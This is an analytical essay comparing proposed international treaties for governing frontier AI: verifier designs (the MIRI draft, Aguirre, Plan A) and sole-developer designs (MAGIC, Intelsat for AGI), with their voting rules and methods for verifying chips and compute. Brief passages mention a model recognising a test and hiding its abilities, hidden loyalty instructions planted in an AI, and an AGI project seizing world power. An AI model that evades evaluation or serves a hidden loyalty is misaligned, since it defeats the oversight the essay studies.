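Under the draft, either the US or the Chinese inspector can block a run before training begins by refusing permission. During a monitored run, the Technical Body may order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, and it may extend the order to a whole class of runs. A state that discovers a run over the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the Technical Body approves. If inspectors cannot establish what a cluster is doing, its operator must switch it off. The draft also allows for built-in devices that would let the council disable chips remotely.

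If the council finds that a state has broken the treaty, it may require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. The use of force by member states goes beyond these measures and is a matter of enforcement.

Almost all of these rules concern training. Scher and colleagues left the use of existing models largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, running them did not clearly seem enough to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once models can automate much of AI research, a treaty would also need more intrusive controls on how people run them. Their judgement about existing models is now more than a year old, so a drafter should test it against current models before copying the articles. Companies may by then have already trained the dangerous system, in which case a ban on larger training runs would come too late.

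### Two other ways to divide the powers

To address this gap, Aguirre (2025) proposes in *Keep the Future Human* hard caps on the compute used to run AI systems as well as to train them. An international agency would set the caps, which would be legally binding in member states and enforced in hardware by building security features like those in modern phones into AI chips. Governments would begin at home with standard accounting for compute, strict liability for the makers of the most dangerous systems, and regulation tiered by risk, and international agreements would follow.

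Limits with direct legal force make a violation simple to establish, because a company that exceeds the cap breaks its own country's law and no council has to vote. But they require a major concession from national parliaments, which would be letting an outside agency change what counts as an offence whenever it lowered the cap. Police and courts would also remain national, so a government that wanted a training run to go ahead could fail to prosecute.

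The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more decentralised design in July 2026. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and the countries verify one another's compliance. There is no single global regulator, so no country has to accept orders from an international official.

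Plan A also differs from the MIRI draft on research. It would slow the improvement of training methods but keep the ideas public, and it would not penalise researchers for sharing what they know. But somebody could publish a method so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and limits on data centres would then achieve little. Secrecy would only partly remove this danger, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it without the other's knowledge.

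### A planned run ten times over the limit

To see the difference in strength, suppose a company plans a training run ten times larger than the treaty allows, and whoever is responsible for verification learns of the plan.

Under Plan A, no international body could intervene. The company's own government would have to stop it. Other governments could present their evidence, demand action and decide what to do if none followed.

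Under Aguirre's scheme, the run would be illegal in the company's own country, so the national authorities would act without a special order from the agency. If the caps were already built into the chips, the hardware might prevent the run from finishing.

The MIRI draft goes furthest. A run at ten times its limit would use 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspectors could not approve it unless the Technical Body had granted an exemption, for example for medical technology. Either council member could veto that exemption. If the company had concealed its plan, the council could order a challenge inspection and, if it found a violation, require the state to give up the chips.

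A verifier would have little time to act in any of these cases. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, and 100,000 chips would do it in about 28 hours. Under the draft's dispute procedure, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Even a challenge inspection could arrive when the run was nearly over, since the state has 24 hours to open the site after the council decides. A verifier should therefore insist above all on advance notice and prior approval, because an order to halt a run is worthless once the run is finished.

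The outcome also changes if the company is American or Chinese and has its government's support. The council then cannot order an inspection or find a violation, because that government has to agree to both. The Technical Body could still refuse permission on paper, and the other power could still act alone. So for the two states most able to build superintelligence, the strictest of the three designs falls back on the rivals verifying each other, which is roughly where Plan A starts.

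### Introducing the powers in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to grant all this at once, and they sketch an illustrative path in six stages, without dates.

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin to track chips and to study methods of verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and tell each other in advance about large training runs.
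3. They negotiate the limits and test the verification methods on each other.
4. The treaty takes effect, with its bans and inspections.
5. States use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build it safely.

Arms control has often developed in this order, from exchanges of information to binding limits. But binding rights of inspection come only in the fourth stage, while chips spread and methods improve during the first three. A drafter could bring some of the inspection forward by including a register of large data centres, with a right to visit them. The register would be useful before anyone had agreed on a threshold, and it would show how many chips the later limits had to cover.

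### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Governments had by then reached parts of the first two stages. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI. This political statement is not a treaty and gives nobody the right to inspect anything. The same month, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel resembles the secure communications in MIRI's second stage. It could help prevent either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but each government decides what to report through it, and neither may enter the other's data centres.

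On 23 November the United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Testing and oversight might one day involve inspectors. But Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as a way to help each country build its own mechanisms for assessing risk.

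The summit's formal result, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly about capacity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips, and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. None of this includes a right of inspection. The emphasis on capacity reflects a real shortage. High-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Gill's figures in Mediafax, so many states could not staff an inspection today even if they had the right to one.

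In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they may sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. A government can refuse a product without entering a data centre. But such a rule would do little to control a model that a developer kept for its own use, which may be where a covert project or dangerous experiment first appears.

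The UN's follow-up is still at the discussion stage. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will inherit the one-year target. The General Assembly has scheduled a 2027 session in New York of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for exchanging views. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses research and can supply evidence, but it has no inspectors. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* records that in Bridgetown, Guterres cited the panel's first report, which found that safeguards trail capabilities. If the UN learned tomorrow of a planned run of 10²⁵ FLOP, its officials could ask the company's government for an explanation, but that government could refuse to answer.

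## Powers a sole developer needs

To protect its monopoly, a sole developer needs nearly all the rules that a verifier needs. Its treaty must also settle who owns the systems it builds, who decides when to release them and who gets the money they earn. Two proposals cover these matters in some detail. MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023, would be open to every state. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, describes a coalition led by the United States and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The plan is called Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

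### What exclusivity requires in law

A treaty binds the states that sign it but not the companies in them, so each member would have to pass a law against frontier training on its own territory, with an exception for the international body. MAGIC would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, while members of Forethought's project would forbid runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher. If training methods improve threefold each year, a developer held to 10²⁴ FLOP would need about six years to match what 10²⁷ FLOP can do today. Companies might also rush to start their largest runs after the treaty is signed but before the laws pass, so the treaty should set a date for the ban and require members to pass their laws before then.

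The body also needs chips. It can own them, as MAGIC would in its own facility, or pay companies to build systems for it, which is Forethought's plan. Either way, it needs an agreement with each host state, so that a local court or ministry can't seize the machines or demand a copy of what is on them.

Under Forethought's draft, the project would own the models and all other intellectual property, whichever company did the work. Patents are of limited use to a sole developer because a patent normally makes the method public. A body that wants to prevent dangerous methods from spreading has to keep them secret and rely on the ban to stop competitors.

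A sole developer has to make the product decisions that a verifier can leave to companies. If only one organisation may offer an AI that does most office work, its decisions about when to release that AI, to whom and at what price will affect jobs in every country. No existing technical agency has comparable power over national economies. The rules for making these decisions deserve at least as much of a drafter's attention as the ban on other developers.

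### MAGIC: one laboratory for the world

Many proposals rely on auditors who test a finished model. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model's abilities may grow quickly during training, so somebody must watch throughout and be able to abort the run. This is part of their case for a monopoly, with all such training in one central facility. Their argument does not fully support that conclusion, since the treaty drafted by MIRI also provides for inspectors who can halt a run in progress but do not build models themselves.

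Hausenloy and colleagues' argument from competition is better. They want to replace today's models, whose internal workings nobody understands well, with designs whose limits are known in advance. Such designs would probably take longer to develop and be less capable. A company that adopted them would lose customers to one that did not, whereas a monopoly would have no competitors to lose customers to. Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence so far that the safer designs work.

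Even this cautious research could be dangerous. One approach is to make a smaller model equally capable, since it should be easier to understand. But anyone who applied the same method to the largest models would make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its results before sharing them, even with scientists from its member states.

The facility would be among the most secure on Earth. Staff would work in separate compartments, on computers cut off from the internet, and would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would face prison for disclosing secrets and could not join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

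They take encouragement from the Manhattan Project, which they say the US military kept secret although about 130,000 people worked on it. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to Moscow. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) instead uses the example of laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. That precedent seems closer, because germs, like model weights, can multiply once somebody has carried them out of the building.

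A single laboratory may also get stuck on one set of ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept fewer than ten linked laboratories instead, each with its own scientific direction, though this would mean more sites to guard. Outside researchers could continue to study AI safety, and in some versions they could use the consortium's chips remotely under its monitoring. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical images or detect fraud.

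Hausenloy and colleagues would open membership to every state and want broad participation in the ban, but they would limit the most advanced research to a small group of recruits chosen for expertise, security and, as far as possible, nationality. Members with no scientists in the laboratory would still get its results. The first results would be scientific, such as new medical treatments, and would cost almost nothing to share. If the consortium later built safe general-purpose systems, members would divide the economic gains equitably.

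Hausenloy and colleagues don't define "equitably" or give a voting rule. *Taking control* (2023) makes MAGIC part of a wider set of policies and would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had found it safe and beneficial. A treaty would have to name those leaders and experts and specify what happens when they disagree. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave political feasibility aside, although they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start by banning large training runs at home, and that a treaty could grow out of those bans.

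### Intelsat for AGI: a coalition with shareholders

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from what the United States might accept. Its model is the original Intelsat, because the United States could have built a global satellite system alone but chose to share control of it. The United States and its allies signed the first agreements in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, so for those it had to persuade some of its allies.

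Intelsat for AGI would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could do the same, but would not get a vote. A board would govern the project, with representatives of every country that had put in more than 1% of the investment.

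The monopoly would have exceptions. A member could let a company train above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and overseers verified that the model could not automate much of AI research. The condition targets this ability because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress becomes very fast. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes the related argument that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones, such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically possible. It may well be impossible, because a model that writes excellent software for a bank can probably also write software for an AI laboratory.

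The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips from its partners. Those partners could also pressure it, for example by withholding the Dutch machines that chip factories need. The Europeans had no such leverage in the 1960s, when they considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but found that they lacked the technology.

### What the voting rule allows

Each member would have votes in proportion to its share of the project's equity. The United States would hold 52%, the eight other founders together 15%, and later buyers 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the limit on training, whether or not they join. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

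The table assumes that other countries have bought all the later shares and that every share carries a vote.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| The United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| The United States and everyone except the other founders | 85% | Passes | Fails, because only one founder agrees |

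The United States could thus pass any ordinary decision, even if every other member objected. It could also block any major one, since the rest of the world's 48% falls well short of two thirds. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five other founders. If all eight other founders agreed, their 15 points would be just enough.

The allies' main protection is the count of founders, which would let any four founders stop a major decision, however few votes they held. Without it, the United States could combine with the later buyers, reach 75% of the votes and overrule all eight of its partners.

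Forethought includes this condition in the summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission is serious because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of those votes. The United States could then pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. It could also do this on the first day, before anyone had bought the later shares, unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total. A drafter should put the founders' condition into the treaty and fix each country's votes separately from its shares.

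The list of major decisions needs equal care. It includes choosing the company that develops the AGI, constraining the document that sets out how the AI should behave, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and judging whether a country is in good standing. It omits changing the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, so the United States could apparently raise or lower the limit by itself. "Deploying" is also ambiguous. If the project used a new model only inside its own laboratory, to design the next one, the United States might argue that it had not deployed anything, even though this could be the most consequential use of all. A policy on safe development, which would also need two thirds of the votes, could close this gap if it covered internal use.

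### Binding every state or inducing outsiders

Hausenloy and colleagues want a universal monopoly, under which a training run above the limit would be illegal everywhere. But a treaty doesn't bind a state that refuses to sign it. For such states they rely on export controls, under which members would deny them AI chips, chip designs and the machines that make chips. This would hurt most countries badly, but would have less effect on a country with its own chip industry.

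Forethought's coalition would claim a monopoly only over its members and give other countries reasons to respect that monopoly. Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. A country that trained above the limit without permission, or attacked a member, would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with the coalition.

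The money might not be much of an incentive. Half of the 10% share would be split equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and every country outside the founding group qualified, those countries would receive about $13 a year for each of their 7.4 billion people. The United States would receive about $1,500 per American, though it would also have paid for about half the project. Access to the models and the promise about sovereignty would probably be worth more to outsiders than the money. But outsiders would have no vote on major decisions unless their shares carried one, which the draft leaves unclear, and no obvious way to hold the coalition to its promise.

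These inducements would most need to work on China. It could buy into the project, but it would not be a founder and its later shares could never exceed 23%. Chinese companies train their own frontier models, so the government might reasonably refuse. Forethought accepts that its coalition is less likely to include China than a UN-led project would be, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. It excludes Taiwan from the founders to make Chinese membership easier, even though Taiwan makes the most advanced chips.

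*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments back the same laboratory instead. That would remove the main reason for racing, but Forethought presumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder. The choice between a coalition monopoly and a joint U.S.-China one therefore depends on what one expects of the two countries. The coalition is easier to found, but if China stays outside and keeps building, the allies will still have a rival after merging their own projects.

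### The objection from concentrated power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a successful AGI project could come to govern the world without anyone having chosen it to. The project's board decides whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project may be able to disarm other countries and stop any competitor. Forethought calls this speculative, and much depends on how fast and for how long AI progress accelerates. A sole developer increases this danger because its treaty removes the other projects that might have restrained it. The limitations of MAGIC that Hausenloy and colleagues list do not include abuse of power by the consortium itself.

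Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, such as a hidden instruction that makes an AI loyal to one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker relative to it. And it would work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies could.

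One possible remedy is to let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Another is to forbid the project by law to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Competitors are harder to get rid of than such rules. Forethought doubts that the rules would hold, because a project that had become powerful enough could ignore or repeal them.

Defenders of a joint project answer that the alternatives concentrate power too. A private company might build an AGI that obeys its chief executive, or its government might hastily take over the company. An international project would at least have several governments watching one another. Forethought argues that each government would demand checks because it feared the others, and that leaders who want to be dictators are unusual in democracies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects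 fewer doubts about legitimacy if several democratically accountable governments form the project than if one country runs it. *ai centralization and the one ring*, an essay that sets out to present only the worries about a single project, acknowledges that many separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

This is a good reply to someone who prefers a purely American project, but a weaker one to someone who prefers several regulated companies, since those companies and their governments would also watch one another. Its strength also depends on how much power the partners have. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would host half the computing power and control daily business. Switches that let the founders shut down data centres, and encrypted weights that no country could unlock alone, would give the partners a physical check as well as a legal one.

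The coalition also represents few people. Its founders have less than a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of the rest of the world. It replies that the United States would reject a global democracy, and that the largest gain comes from moving beyond one ruler. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. These ratios may fairly measure the variety of moral views in charge, but they give the billions without a vote little reason to accept the arrangement.

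Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. This is some reason to start with democracies, but people's views on government at home are weak evidence of how their delegates would vote on an international board.

### Interim terms

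Forethought's other safeguard is to make the first arrangement temporary. Nobody knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence, and people may do it better later with help from AI. The draft treaty would therefore run until members agreed on definitive terms, no later than 2045 or five years after AGI was developed, whichever came first. If it were unclear whether AGI had arrived, a committee of experts would decide.

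Intelsat's members renegotiated its terms. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and the American company that managed the network began to hand over its role. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought notes that if American dominance in AI grew instead, the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

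Five years also looks too long in the scenario that worries Forethought. If AGI led to superintelligence within months, the project might be able to dictate the new terms well before the talks were due. The draft does not say what happens if the talks fail. The partners should settle this at the founding, when they have the most to bargain with because the United States still needs their chips, money and researchers. One possibility is to cut the American share to 40% automatically and ban the training of larger models until a new agreement is in force.

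## Worldwide verification, and whether a sole developer can do without it

A body that forbids training runs has to know whether anyone is carrying them out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that RAND published before peer review, divide this work into four tasks. States would first declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that:

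1. the declared work took place as described;
2. it complied with the rules;
3. the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
4. nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

"Large" here means the work of thousands of advanced AI chips over several months. A state that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so the system is only about as reliable as those checks.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could begin using the human methods almost at once, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Without much more engineering work,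 the technical methods could probably be evaded by a capable government.

### Finding the chips

Governments could search for secret data centres or track the chips that would fill them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend doing both but relying mainly on tracking chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could check a registry like the one in the MIRI draft by looking for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras could show whether anyone removed chips between visits. All of this uses existing technology, and a registry could be running within a year if governments agreed to admit the inspectors.

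The millions of chips already sold are a bigger problem, since Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. The first version of the registry would depend on owners' declarations, help from the few chipmakers, and intelligence gathering.

Some nuclear safeguards could carry over to AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 IAEA tools. One is the inventory of nuclear material that each site must report. An AI version would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, but Krawec rates its current feasibility as low because no body has the power to demand it. A treaty with either mandate could grant that power. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping records as much more feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Such a database would miss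 whatever a government kept out of public view.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response times would show roughly where it was. It would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted it could make another device pose as the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep the key from a determined government. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop, and longer to replace the existing ones. Adding a small secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

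Data centres are easiest to find when they are huge. Scher and Thiergart think states might detect those with more than 50,000 AI chips. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100s is harder to pick out because it needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Most of the industry's power goes to ordinary computing, so high electricity use is weak evidence of AI work. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, which makes the size of any single building a less reliable sign of a large run.

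### Checking what declared chips compute

A registry shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. Chip owners will not want to show foreign inspectors their model weights or their customers' data, so engineers are looking for ways to prove compliance without revealing either.

One way is for each chip to keep the evidence itself, in a signed record of the code and data it had used. An agreed program could then check the record without revealing its contents. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

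That pilot is weak evidence for a treaty between rivals, because the companies that design, make and operate the chips may all answer to the government under inspection. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies. Owners usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

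Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties because both sides could examine them before installation and fit them to existing chips. A network tap would record a random sample of the traffic between chips, which inspectors could compare with the declared job. But a tap that captured all the traffic would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips.

Verification with sensors would work more like an audit. Inspectors would use measurements such as power use to estimate how much computing a data centre had done. They would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared jobs on other computers, check that the results matched, and subtract the confirmed work from the total. A large remainder would suggest a hidden job. The two sides would first need computers that both trusted, which could take years to arrange. Researchers also have not yet found reliable ways to detect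 results faked to pass the test.

A cruder method could be ready sooner. Inspectors could arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it could not usefully join a large training run, in which chips must keep exchanging their adjustments to the model. Scher and Thiergart think the method would take only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. However, it relies on training continuing to need fast connections, a need that research on training across distant sites aims to reduce.

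If governments wanted an agreement before the better tools were ready, they could let inspectors work inside the data centres and read the code. That would work with present technology, but the owners would give up some of the secrets that the tools are supposed to protect.

### Witnesses, interviews and intelligence

A large AI project has many potential witnesses. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These counts probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

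A whistle-blower programme would give such people a safe way to report a violation and a reason to do so. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Regular meetings between staff and inspectors would make it harder for an employer to silence anyone. These programmes need no new technology, and whistle-blowing has worked against a state before. Wasil recounts how Iranian whistle-blowers revealed their country's secret nuclear programme, which the IAEA then inspected and found to be in violation.

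A government could respond by restricting a covert project to a few carefully chosen people. Having AI systems do more of the research would also reduce the number of human witnesses. Interviews might catch people who would never volunteer information, but colleagues can agree on a false story. Scher lists research into better lie detection as an option. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it, and that caution seems right because any secret police would find better lie detection useful.

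Intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects without permission, and they have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations. Smaller states could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, but this would fail if the two powers agreed to overlook each other's violations.

A tip is of limited use unless inspectors are allowed to follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request challenge inspections of one another, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Wasil gives a recent case in which such an inspection might have mattered. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, yet the convention's inspectorate opened no official investigation. An AI treaty should probably let inspectors act on credible evidence without waiting for a government to make an accusation.

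### Monitoring research

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, lists 28 measures, including search warrants, sting operations and checks on the code that AI companies write.

Some of these measures could start now in known laboratories. Auditors could work inside research companies, as resident inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Five or more employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that their company was doing no forbidden research. These statements would take little effort, but a well-organised conspiracy could easily produce false ones.

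Automatic code review needs more development. An AI program would read all of a company's code and alert a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Similar programs already look for bugs. Inspectors would need proof that the program had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A narrower version would examine only the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A covert laboratory might still invent such a method, but it could not scale it up on declared chips without exposing it to review.

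Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a covert laboratory would need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

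Criminal penalties might deter many people before any inspection. Scher guesses that they would cut total effort in frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A drop that large is more believable for companies, which need investors and insurance, than for a secret project whose own government would have to prosecute it.

### What the monopoly proposals concede

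A sole developer needs worldwide verification, because its monopoly depends on a ban that somebody has to check. The American consultants of 1946 accepted this for atomic energy, and the main proposals for an AI monopoly are based on the same premise.

Hausenloy and colleagues compare the mutual verification among MAGIC's signatories with proposals for an "IAEA for AI", and they mention physical access to data centres, a directory of chips and closer monitoring of the chip supply chain. Their plan for a sole developer therefore includes most of a verifier's functions.

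Within each country, they expect the records cloud companies already keep to be enough. Those records may expose a customer who breaks the rules with no help from the cloud company, but not a government that orders the company to keep quiet or uses its own data centre. International inspectors have to plan for such a government. Baker and colleagues do this by assuming that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all be working together to deceive the inspectors.

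Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI also depends on verification. Overseers must check any run above 10²⁷ FLOP that the project lets a member make. A country outside the project keeps its benefits only if it has "verifiably" not exceeded that limit without permission. The draft creates no inspectorate to check either group. Checking outsiders would be especially awkward, because inspectors would need access to countries that had chosen not to join.

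The exception for members would also require the overseers to judge whether a new model could automate AI research, a task that a monopoly is supposed to avoid. Scher notes that nobody can yet set a reliable upper limit on a model's abilities. Tests can show that a model has a skill, but failing them doesn't prove that it lacks the skill, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have recognised the test.

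### Which mandate is easier to verify

Suppose inspectors find a large training run outside the body's control. Under a total ban or a monopoly without exceptions, the run itself is a violation, as a national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plans. Under licensing, the inspectors must find out whether the company had permission, whether it is training the model it described, and whether its safety tests were genuine.

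| Task | Verifier that licenses large runs | Verifier that bans them | Sole developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find undeclared clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule out hidden runs on declared clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that declared jobs are genuine | Yes, including the code and data of licensed runs | Enough to show that each job is below the limit | As under a ban for outsiders, and in full for the developer |
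| Judge whether large runs are safe | For every licensed company | Only if the treaty allows exemptions | For the developer, and for any company with an exemption |

The advantage in the last row is real, because judging a model's safety is difficult and the inspectors would have fewer models to judge. But it does little to strengthen the system as a whole, because a cheat looks for the weakest check. That is probably the search for undeclared clusters, which is as necessary under a monopoly as under licensing.

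Inspectors would still have to tell forbidden training runs from lawful computing, since Forethought's proposal gives members the right to buy frontier chips. This would be easier if the sole developer held most of the world's advanced chips, because few outsiders would have a cluster big enough for a forbidden run.

### Checking the developer itself

With a sole developer, inspectors must also check the one organisation that may lawfully build the dangerous systems, a job they would not have under a ban. They know where it is, but if its safety claims look doubtful, they have no competitor's work to compare with its own.

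Scher and Thiergart outline how an international body could use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause one, that other safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The body would approve or reject the argument before training or use. It would then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the developer had followed its plan, check that the model it tested was the one in use, and keep the weights in a few places where it could monitor what the model was doing.

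The sole developer would have reasons to depart from an approved plan, because safeguards cost money and a plan that covers only research inside the laboratory would rule out profitable uses elsewhere. The tools for checking its compliance are as immature as those for checking companies, so at first inspectors would have to read its code and watch its staff at work. Even perfect checks would only show that the developer had kept to the safety case, which could itself be wrong.

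The kill switches and divided weights of Intelsat for AGI would let partner governments intervene, but they would not know when to do so without knowing what the project was doing. If the project secretly trained a model to favour one country, its partners might see no reason to shut anything down. They would need their own inspectors inside the project, with access to training data and test results.

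MAGIC's strict secrecy would make such inspections harder, since few staff would see enough to recognise wrongdoing and fewer would dare to report it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a monitoring agency to ensure that MAGIC uses the best safety techniques. A treaty should make this agency independent of the laboratory's management and give every employee a legal right to speak to it.

### Detecting a run of 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP

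How hard a training run is to detect depends heavily on the treaty's threshold, which is 10²⁴ FLOP for MAGIC and 10²⁷ for Forethought. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ in about 290 days. This assumed speed is less than half the one in the MIRI draft, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data.

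The table uses Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s. Its last row compares each cluster with the 1.5–2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration | About 29 days | About 289 days |
| Power | About 1.2 megawatts | About 120 megawatts |
| Share of one year's H100s | One in 1,500–2,000 | One in 15–20 |

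The smaller run would be very hard to find from outside. Its power use would not stand out, and it could be over before an informant had reached an inspector. It is also smaller than the runs Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to catch, which use thousands of chips over several months. A registry could help, but inspectors using it would have to notice that about one chip in 2,000 was missing.

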